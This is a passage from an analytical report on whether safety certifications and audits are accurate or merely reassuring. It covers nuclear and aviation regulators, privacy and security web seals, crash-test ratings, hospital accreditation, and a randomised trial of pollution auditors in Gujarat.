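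The AEC was chiefly trying to attract private investors, so its history is better evidence about a duty to promote nuclear power than about a wish to calm the public. It also failed to win lasting public confidence. Walker and Wellock find that putting weapons and promotion first gradually undermined belief in its safety programmes. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and regulation. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the split to a law that President Ford signed that October. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate agency for energy research and development opened on the same day in January 1975.

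The aviation regulator, the FAA, had a similar dual mandate from 1958, when Congress charged it with both regulating aviation and encouraging its growth. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, and critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts that the Secretary of Transportation then asked Congress to re-examine the mandate, and that Congress removed the promotion language in October. In the Senate debate (Congressional Record, 1996), Senator Ron Wyden described an official who believes better flight recorders would greatly improve safety but knows they are expensive. Under the old law, Wyden said, that official had to weigh safety against the cost to the industry.

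Wyden's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a regulator with no duty to promote anything must decide which safety equipment is worth its price. A promotional duty gives officials a reason to count the industry's growth as the agency's own success. Deleting the duty from the statute removes the legal basis for that view, but officials may still hold it.

**The approver chooses criteria that the public can see.** Suppose an inspector of fairground rides can check either the barriers and paintwork or the welds. Careless operators can afford paint, so the visible check passes 95% of safe rides and 80% of unsafe ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.19. The weld test passes 90% of safe rides and 20% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 4.5. Visitors may well find the fresh paint more reassuring. O'Neill describes the same distortion in hospitals, where staff who have to tick performance boxes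 watch "the boxes and not the patient". Some visible features do matter, such as the bar that holds a rider in the seat, but it is a problem when the approver chooses features because they are visible.

An authority that wants public acceptance may time an approval to suit the public mood, hurrying it while enthusiasm is high or holding it back after a frightening accident. In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill that would have made the Atomic Energy Commission build six pilot reactors, but Walker and Wellock report that the impatience behind the bill put great pressure on the agency to show results. A delay after an accident is harder to interpret because the accident may have revealed a hazard. Public mood has distorted the timing only if the authority would have decided sooner on the same evidence in a calmer year.

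**An authority may keep safety failures out of public view.** Wyden complained that American passengers could find out how often an airline was late or damaged luggage, but had to use the Freedom of Information Act to learn whether it had paid a fine for breaking a major safety law. An authority that worries about public confidence has an obvious reason to leave such records hard to get. It may also have a legitimate reason, because crude figures mislead. Wyden noted that the existing records did not clearly separate accidents from lesser incidents, and that a flight attendant's broken leg should not count the same as an engine losing power in mid-air. The 1996 law addressed this by requiring the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, to publish safety information, and Wyden wanted uniform definitions to go with it.

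**Users relax their own care.** Relying on a good certificate is sensible, but taking less care does harm when it adds more risk than the certification removes. In the invented market, the lax mark cuts a buyer's chance of getting an unsafe product by only about a third. The mark leaves the buyer worse off if they also stop taking precautions and this makes an unsafe product more than about 1.5 times as likely to cause injury. Under the strict test, the threshold is about 14.5 times. Weak approval with strong publicity is therefore the dangerous combination, and it can reverse the earlier argument for a famous but lax mark.

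### When acceptance and accuracy conflict

An authority that finds a safe product safe, and explains why, serves both aims at once. They conflict only when four conditions hold together:

- The public cannot readily tell an accurate approval from an inaccurate one.
- Accuracy costs the approver something, such as money, delay or an unwelcome refusal.
- The approver has discretion over the criteria, the timing or the verdict.
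- The approver gains from acceptance now and expects to lose little if harm appears later.

The AEC plainly met the first three. The fourth is less clear. Supporters of nuclear power had a strong reason to be cautious, because they knew that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back many years. But the AEC and industry leaders also thought a disastrous accident very unlikely, which weakened that reason. An approver's long-term interest in public confidence protects people only to the extent that the approver believes something could go wrong.

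### What each view predicts

The table compares the findings to expect if approvals stay accurate despite the pursuit of public acceptance with those to expect if approvals mainly reassure the public.

| Evidence | If approvals stay accurate | If approvals mainly reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Accident and fraud records | Certified things do better than similar uncertified ones | Certified things do no better, or do worse |
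| Audit reports | Reports agree with independent measurements | Reports look satisfactory whatever the measurements show |
| Reactions to labels | A label backed by a stronger test earns more trust | An empty seal earns about as much trust as a real one |
| Investigations of disasters | The approver looked for the hazard and missed it | The approver had grounds for concern and gave way to cost, speed or image |
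| Trust surveys | Trust follows the safety record | Trust follows publicity |

Murray Edelman's theory implies that reassurance should work best where results are hardest to observe, so the gap between trust and safety should be wider for rare or delayed harms than for frequent, obvious ones. Power's account implies that paperwork will improve more than outcomes. On O'Neill's view, a good system should increase how much more people trust safe things than unsafe ones, which could lower the average level of trust. A rise in trust after an approval is consistent with all of these views, so it isn't evidence for one over the others.

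## Are certified things safer? Field comparisons

To find out whether a certificate is evidence of safety, researchers need a measure of safety that does not come from the certifier. Such measures are scarce because certification exists mainly where safety is hard to observe. For a few certifications, researchers have used measures such as the junk mail that follows a visit to a website, police records of car crashes, and deaths among hospital patients. The results vary a good deal from one certification to another.

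### Privacy seals

Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The sample was about half a million popular sites, as ranked by a large American internet provider. Edelman looked up each site in data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a new email address in every web form they found and counted the messages each address received. They also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan them for spyware, and they checked sites for scams and links to other bad sites.

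By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). The seal appeared on 0.169% of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) and 0.379% of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198), a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 39 to 1 for popular sites overall and about 17 to 1 for those with the seal. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less if it had the seal.

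Some of the gap could reflect the kinds of site that buy seals. Complex sites, for instance, give an automated test more chances to find a problem. In Edelman's regressions, the seal is still associated with lower trustworthiness after controlling for a site's traffic and type (.com, .org or other). The association is about a third weaker among sites that offer downloads or sign-up forms, but it remains statistically significant.

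A more serious doubt is whether SiteAdvisor measured what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. Maxmoolah.com, which promised "free" gifts, held the seal even though an address entered there drew 485 emails a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could satisfy TRUSTe and fail SiteAdvisor without either being wrong. Edelman answers that users take a seal as a general sign of good business practice. On that reasoning, the study is a fair test of whether certified sites live up to what users think the seal means, but not of whether TRUSTe applied its own rules.

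Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He disclosed this in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a 2006 post announcing the first version of the study, and argued that SiteAdvisor's methods could be judged on their merits. Since the tests were largely automated, the connection probably did not change the result for any one site, but it may have influenced the choice of measure.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every site that did had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would err in the other direction. It said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out had left the programme and that a third had appeared on the membership list because of a database error. Edelman answered that Maxmoolah, one of the two that had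 left, had held the seal for at least 13 months and had behaved badly all along.

Both sides could be right. If every applicant had to improve, TRUSTe may have made its members better than they would otherwise have been while still attracting worse sites than average, like the climbing gym seal in the earlier example. Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe below its reply, drew much the same distinction, writing that Edelman's job was to "weed out the bad guys" and TRUSTe's was to make companies change their practices. But a visitor deciding whether to hand over an email address needs someone to have screened out the bad sites.

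There is little sign that TRUSTe did much to discipline its members. According to Edelman, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices or lose its seal. TRUSTe said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including its public termination of Gratis Internet, a company that sold the personal details of 7.2 million users. Edelman notes that TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it.

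TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 listed in January 2006. This fits the model in which a certifier builds a reputation with good members and then lowers its standards. However, Edelman had no measurements from the early years and judged every site by its later behaviour, so the figures show a change in which sites were members, not in how members behaved at the time.

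In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed private privacy seals as an alternative to regulation. It later brought a case against TRUSTe, alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 the company failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual recertification it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The allegations suggest that a seal could stay on a site without the yearly review users had reason to expect. They do not establish that the unchecked sites were bad, and they mostly concern years after Edelman's data.

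BBBOnline, a rival privacy seal run by the Better Business Bureau, did better than TRUSTe. Only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. BBBOnline examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

BBBOnline's seal may have been informative, but only three of its member sites failed, which is too few to settle the question. If its members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have failed, and three or fewer would have failed by chance about one time in fourteen. None of Edelman's regression estimates for BBBOnline is statistically significant. The printed estimate for complex sites is negative, although Edelman writes that the favourable result holds for them too.

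### Website security seals

Companies that sell security seals make a more specific promise, that they have scanned the site and found no weaknesses or malicious software. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten such companies, whose seals sold for between $84 and $2,388 a year. The researchers found 8,302 sites with seals, more than a third of them shops. They then matched 2,238 of these sites with others that had no seal, belonged to the same category and ranked within ten places of them in popularity.

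The researchers checked each site for nine signs of good or bad security practice that are visible from outside. Three differed significantly between sites with and without seals. Sites without seals more often used tokens that prevent other sites from submitting forms in a user's name (11.9% against 6.4%) and stopped other sites from displaying their pages inside a frame (5.1% against 3.7%). Sites with seals more often kept scripts from reading their cookies (42.3% against 30.0%).

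Van Goethem and colleagues conclude that sites with seals are no more secure than sites without them, provided that poor security practice goes with a higher chance of a break-in. The conclusion depends on that condition because they did not measure break-ins. Sites with seals did better on only one measure, the cookie setting, which earlier research they cite links to a lower risk of some kinds of break-in. The comparison therefore shows no clear advantage for either group, but it does not establish that the two are equally safe.

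A further experiment helps explain why the seals might add so little. The researchers built an online shop with twelve known flaws and had eight of the companies scan it. The other two checked that the shop was a real business. The best scan found five of the eleven flaws it was meant to cover, and two scans found none. Three general-purpose scanning programs, which anyone could run on their own site, found five or six of eleven.

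Six of the eight companies each found at least one flaw, so they would still have told the owner to fix something. But an owner who fixed everything the best scan reported could have displayed that company's seal with at least six known flaws remaining.

The researchers also asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to test them by hand. Nine agreed. Testers spent at most one working day on each and found severe weaknesses in seven. Sites with seals can therefore have serious flaws, but these tests don't show whether they are more or less secure than other sites, because the researchers did not test any sites without seals in the same way. The nine that agreed also may not be typical of sites with seals.

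If a site's owner does not fix a reported weakness within a grace period of up to a week, most of the seal companies make the seal invisible. A visitor then cannot tell a site that has just failed from one that never applied. Only about 0.6% of the million most popular sites carried any of the ten seals, so a missing seal gives almost no information. The most widely used seal, Norton's, stayed visible even when a scan had found weaknesses.

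### Crash-test stars

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, crashes new cars with instrumented dummies inside and awards the cars up to five stars. The stars are ratings, not pass/fail certificates, but they raise the same question of whether cars with more stars protect people better on the road.

Researchers study crashes between two cars because overall injury rates depend on how owners drive as well as on how safe their cars are, whereas two cars that hit each other are in the same collision. Suppose that five-star cars collide with two-star cars of the same weight. Both drivers are injured in 100 crashes, only the driver of the five-star car in 60, and only the driver of the two-star car in 100. In total, 160 drivers of five-star cars and 200 drivers of two-star cars are injured, so the risk of injury is 20% lower in the five-star cars. With real crashes, researchers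 also have to correct for weight, because a heavier car protects its own occupants better.

*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, an early comparison, found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating for severe and fatal injuries, with no significant difference for minor injuries. Later Swedish data show a similar pattern. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury and a 68% (±32 points) lower risk of fatal injury. In a larger set of about 200,000 crashes, the reduction in fatal injuries was 40%.

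The stars therefore seem informative about the severe crashes that the tests imitate. They are a less reliable guide to a particular model, because a correlation across groups of cars may not hold for each car in a group. The two-car method also cannot rule out differences between the people in the cars. If older and frailer people tended to drive two-star cars, those cars would look more dangerous than they are.

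American evidence is more divided. Drivers of cars rated "good" in a frontal test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor", according to *Development of Rear-Seat Occupant Safety Metrics for the Moderate Overlap Frontal Evaluation*, a paper by Edwards, Jagtap and Jermakian, who work for the institute. The federal government has its own test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 35 miles an hour. Government researchers have found that its scores predict deaths and injuries, but several other analysts have found little or no relationship. Crashes that severe account for only about 9% of severe injuries to people wearing seat belts. Dummy readings in the test improved greatly between 1980 and 1990 but have changed little in the past 20 years, and critics argue that manufacturers now tune their cars to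 the test without making them safer on the road.

A rating can also lose its value because it succeeds. In 1995, 16% of the vehicles in the institute's test earned a good rating, and by 2013 all of them did. A mark that every car holds has a likelihood ratio of 1, however safe the cars are, so buyers could no longer use it to choose between new models. The institute has since developed a version of the test with a dummy in the back seat. Euro NCAP's top mark is common but not universal. What Car?'s *The safest cars on sale in 2025* (2025) counted five stars for 14 of the 20 models tested so far that year.

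Euro NCAP has overhauled its tests for 2026 and plans to update them every three years. Smy's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* quotes its secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, as saying that a wider range of test scenarios would keep manufacturers from engineering cars to meet a narrow set of targets. The new programme also examines driver-assistance systems in ordinary driving, partly to make them more acceptable to drivers who find the warnings annoying. Public acceptance matters for safety here because a warning system can't prevent crashes once the driver has switched it off.

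### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must be inspected, but they can choose the inspector. About three quarters pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, and the rest rely on a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by state agencies, using data on 4.2 million admissions for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery.

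The researchers adjusted for patients' age and recorded illnesses and for the hospital's size, location and teaching status. Among medical patients, 10.2% died within 30 days of admission to an accredited hospital, compared with 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. This difference did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes. The death rate among surgical patients was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), and patients rated them slightly lower (3.2 stars against 3.4).

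The results suggest that patients gain little by choosing a hospital with private accreditation over one that a state agency has inspected. They cannot show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in the study had to pass some form of inspection.

Pellegrini (2019), in the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that accredited and state-inspected hospitals are too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% have fewer than 100 beds, and none is a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and billing records do not show how sick a patient was on arrival. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, but only four state-inspected hospitals had 400 beds or more, leaving few to compare with the large accredited hospitals.

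Lam and colleagues expected the opposite bias, reasoning that wealthier hospitals are more likely to pay for accreditation and may have better results anyway. The study cannot show which bias is larger. Pellegrini's concern is plausible, and it arises elsewhere too. *Hospitals accreditation status in Indonesia* reports slightly, but not significantly, higher death rates in accredited hospitals. It suggests that this may be because most referral hospitals, which receive sicker patients, are accredited.

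Pellegrini also uses the study's results to argue for accreditation, saying that a difference of 0.4 percentage points among three million patients means 12,000 fewer deaths. That would be a large benefit if accreditation caused it. But this argument conflicts with the first one, because if the hospitals are too different to compare, the difference in deaths cannot be credited to accreditation either. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval equivalent to between 3,000 and 24,000 fewer deaths.

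Other research is more favourable. A review by the Joint Commission found that 135 of 170 published statistical analyses favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative, but the Joint Commission sells accreditation and so has an interest in the result. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, counted 15 studies that found better clinical outcomes and five that found no improvement. The favourable findings on deaths came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of those studies compared hospitals that met the standards closely with hospitals that met them poorly, which is evidence that the standards matter, but a patient who sees only the word "accredited" cannot tell how closely a hospital meets them.

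Hospital accreditation has also done little to distinguish one accredited hospital from another. The Joint Commission once had five levels of accreditation, but 99% of the hospitals it surveyed between May 1995 and June 1998 fell into two of them. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compares 24 measures at 1,043 large hospitals accredited by either the Joint Commission or its rival DNV. Such a comparison could help a hospital choose an accreditor, but it cannot show what accreditation itself adds, because every hospital in the sample is accredited.

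### Whether certification caused the difference

Since firms usually choose whether to seek a certificate, these comparisons cannot show whether certification made them safer. Adjusting for size or popularity accounts only for the differences researchers have measured. Stronger evidence on cause comes from following the same things over time, or from changes in inspection that firms did not choose.

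Unannounced hospital inspections allow a useful comparison because their timing is unrelated to when patients fall ill. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before a Joint Commission inspection to three weeks after it. Mortality was lower among patients admitted during the inspection, then returned to its earlier level. The inspectors' presence seems to have improved care temporarily. A certificate based on what inspectors see that week may therefore overstate how safe the hospital is for the rest of the year.

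*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, an evaluation that tracked hospitals before and after accreditation, found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Deaths in hospital rose. Tracking the same hospitals controls for permanent differences between them, but not for changes in their patients. The researchers considered whether newly accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but deaths from heart attacks rose too, which made them doubt that this was the whole explanation.

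The evidence from car seat belts is more encouraging. By 2008 all new American cars had front belts with pretensioners, which tighten the belt in a crash, and load limiters, which then loosen it slightly to protect the chest. But until recently, American frontal tests did not rate how well cars protected rear passengers. Of the 32 vehicles that Edwards and colleagues crashed, nearly all from the model years 2018 to 2022, only 14 had both devices in the rear seat. Euro NCAP began to rate rear-seat protection in frontal crashes in 2015, and by 2020 almost all European vehicles had both devices there. Since many manufacturers sell in both markets, the tests probably explain much of the difference. The same evidence shows that manufacturers closely follow what a test covers and may do little beyond it.

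Before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead, as research on restaurant hygiene grades shows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied Los Angeles County, where restaurants began to post letter grades from their inspections in the window. It found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell relative to the rest of California, and attributed the fall to the grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed the case and found that better data did not support that conclusion. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, so admissions there were bound to fall once it ended. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading saw the same fall.

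### What the informative marks have in common

The table sets out how each mark works beside what the comparisons found.

| Mark | Who gets a public result | What the certifier examines | Safety compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe privacy seal | Applicants that pass | Mainly the applicant's own statements | Worse than sites without the seal |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | Applicants that pass | Policies, practices and complaint record | Possibly better, on thin evidence |
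| Website security seals | Usually only paying sites that pass | Automated scans from outside | No clear difference |
| Crash-test stars | Cars that do badly as well as those that do well | Forces on dummies in a crash | Better in severe crashes, though the US evidence is disputed |
| Hospital accreditation | Hospitals that choose a private accreditor | Mostly staffing, policies and procedures | Little or no better than state inspection |
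| Restaurant grades | Restaurants with poor grades as well as good ones | Hygiene on the day of inspection | No reliable evidence of less illness |

Of the six marks, crash-test stars have the best record. The marks differ in too many ways to prove which feature matters most, but the stars' most obvious advantage is that the test comes close to the actual harm. A dummy's chest compresses for much the same reason as a driver's. By contrast, a privacy policy can be complete and accurate on a site that sends hundreds of emails a week, and a hospital can have its procedures in order while its patients do no better than those elsewhere. Lam and colleagues suggest that one reason for their result is that accreditors have concentrated more on structures and processes than on what happens to patients.

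Publishing bad results also helps. A buyer can see that a car has two stars, whereas a website that fails its security scan usually looks like one that was never scanned. Restaurants' poor grades are public too, but the evidence that grading reduced illness did not hold up, so publishing poor results is evidently not enough. A crash test is much better evidence about the next car of the same model than a kitchen inspection is about the following month, because the model's structure stays the same after the test, while the inspection covers only one day.

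Close examination is expensive, which limits how many people it can help. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants when Edelman wrote. It later closed the privacy program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to take part. BBBOnline's other seal, for general reliability, had about fifty thousand members. BBBOnline examined these members less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy.

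## A field experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether certifiers become lenient when applicants pay them comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Comparing certified with uncertified things cannot show this, because certifiers also differ in their tests, their members and much else. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for some auditors and not others, and had independent teams measure the pollution.

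### The audit market before the trial

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured the pollutants in waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The report was in effect a certificate, since it showed the regulator whether the plant met a legal limit.

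The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were not working. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report for the research funder 3ie, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimate that a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees ($850). Plants that chose their own auditor paid about 24,000 on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or stopped auditing because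 they could not produce accurate reports at a profit, much as the owners of good cars withdraw from Akerlof's market.

The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that nobody acted on them. They lost in 2010. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the judges told the regulator to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

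### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
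- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not when one would come.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

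Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the control plants, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. The researchers therefore had two measurements of the same pollutants, taken close together, from plants under each set of rules.

### How the bunching gave the auditors away

The clearest sign of misreporting is in the readings for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At the control plants, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it.

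Bunching of this kind can occur without dishonesty if plants clean up just enough to pass, or if officials set the limit at a level that most plants can narrowly meet. In either case, the true emissions would also bunch below the limit. The colleges instead found only 19% of readings in that narrow band and 59% above the limit.

They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to hide violations would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a narrow pass by default was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low figure.

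The table compares the two sets of measurements. The second row covers eight air and water pollutants, and its figures for the auditors and the reformed plants are calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Control plants, auditors | Control plants, colleges | Reformed plants, auditors | Reformed plants, colleges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
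| All pollutants at or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Across all pollutants, auditors at the control plants passed 29 percentage points more readings than the colleges did. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, roughly 80% smaller. The particulate readings show that some false reporting continued.

These figures show roughly how strong the evidence from a pass was, if we assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. On that assumption, auditors under the old rules passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, so the likelihood ratio of a pass was about 1.5, close to that of the lax test in the earlier example. Under the new rules they passed about 14%, and the ratio rose to about 7. If auditors sometimes failed readings that were within the limit, both ratios would be lower.

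In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Over the two years, the same firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at reformed plants than at control plants, so a tendency for more honest firms to volunteer for the new system does not explain the result. A within-firm comparison that also uses the colleges' measurements shows a difference in the same direction, but it is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own.

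### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network the four economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

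A few control plants with extreme readings account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues prefer the larger figure because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is less certain.

Plants could pollute less and still exceed the legal limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues report that one measure of organic waste in water fell by half, from about 300 milligrams per litre to about 150, but the limit for plants whose waste water gets no further treatment was 30.

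The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, and they made nearly all the reductions. If the regulator had gone on ignoring the reports, better audits might not have reduced pollution.

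The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. But the value of cleaner air and water in Gujarat is very uncertain, and in their report for 3ie they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a net benefit of zero.

### Which of the changes mattered

The trial shows that changing auditors' incentives changed both what they reported and how much the plants polluted. Each rule's contribution is unknown, because the same plants were subject to all the rules and the sample was too small to test them separately.

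Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Spot checks probably had a separate effect, because auditors at control plants reported more accurately after the colleges had checked their work.

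Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would still be tempted to guess.

Vehicle emissions tests in New York State offer evidence on one part of the package, the choice of auditor, because the state fixes the price but lets drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities. Each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a facility's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, that amounts to passing about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages had good reason to be lenient,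 because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and repairs bring in far more than the test fee.

The study was observational, and busy districts differ from quiet ones in other ways. But the researchers found no such effect at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. The effect was concentrated among older cars, for which the rules made it easier to fake a pass. A fixed fee is evidently not enough to keep testers honest when customers can go elsewhere, but a test that is hard to manipulate reduces the number of false passes.

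Who pays for a factory labour inspection has a modest effect on how many violations auditors report. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits that one large auditing company carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers. Comparing audits of the same supplier, they found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations (5.9 instead of 6.5) when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand buying the goods did. No independent team rechecked the factories, so the study cannot show which count was more accurate.

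The effect is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, though the two studies measure different things. One possible reason is that the brand nearly always decided who would pay. A supplier that pays but cannot switch auditors has less influence over the auditor. If so, preventing clients from choosing their auditors matters more than relieving them of the bill.

Paying auditors from a pool also leaves open who funds it. In the trial, the researchers raised the money. Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, and according to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed fee and software picks the auditor. Auditors therefore don't depend on any one plant, but they still depend on the industry as a whole. That dependence would matter for an industry-funded body that set standards for AI.

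Random assignment works well for choosing the auditor, but it is a poor way to decide which plants to inspect most often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a parallel trial that doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants and allocated the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The researchers estimate that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones would have.

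### Certifying things that are harder to check

The Gujarat spot checks worked because the auditors' readings were easy to check. A second team could return within days, sample the same outlet with the same equipment and compare the two numbers. A certifier of flight-control software or a self-driving car has to judge how the system will behave in situations that may come up once in millions of hours. Two teams could test the system competently, agree with each other and miss the same fault, in which case a bonus for matching the second team would reward agreement instead of accuracy.

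A complex product may also behave differently during a test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected when a test was probably under way and changed how the car ran. Repeating the laboratory test would have confirmed the false result, but other measurements gave far more reliable data. The problem was simpler in Gujarat, where auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. This is one reason the colleges came unannounced. If a product can detect a test, the second check has to differ from the first in method as well as timing.

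Random assignment also becomes harder, because it needs several competent certifiers with no ties to the maker. Gujarat had more than thirty audit firms. Where a certifier must spend months learning a system, appointing a new one every year would be wasteful, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Longer assignments have a drawback, since teams in the factory study that included someone who had audited the supplier before reported 4% fewer violations.

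On the other hand, the certifiers of complex products are often large institutions with more to lose than a small audit firm. The researchers thought their reform was less necessary for Gujarat's biggest polluters, partly because engineering colleges already audited them and probably cared more about their reputations. However, the researchers had no data on those audits. Concern for reputation may also be a weak check on certifiers of complex technology, because a false certificate can take years to discover.

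The easiest part of the remedy to apply elsewhere is taking the choice of certifier away from the maker, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. By itself, though, this only removes a reason for the certifier to favor the client, without adding a reason to inspect carefully.

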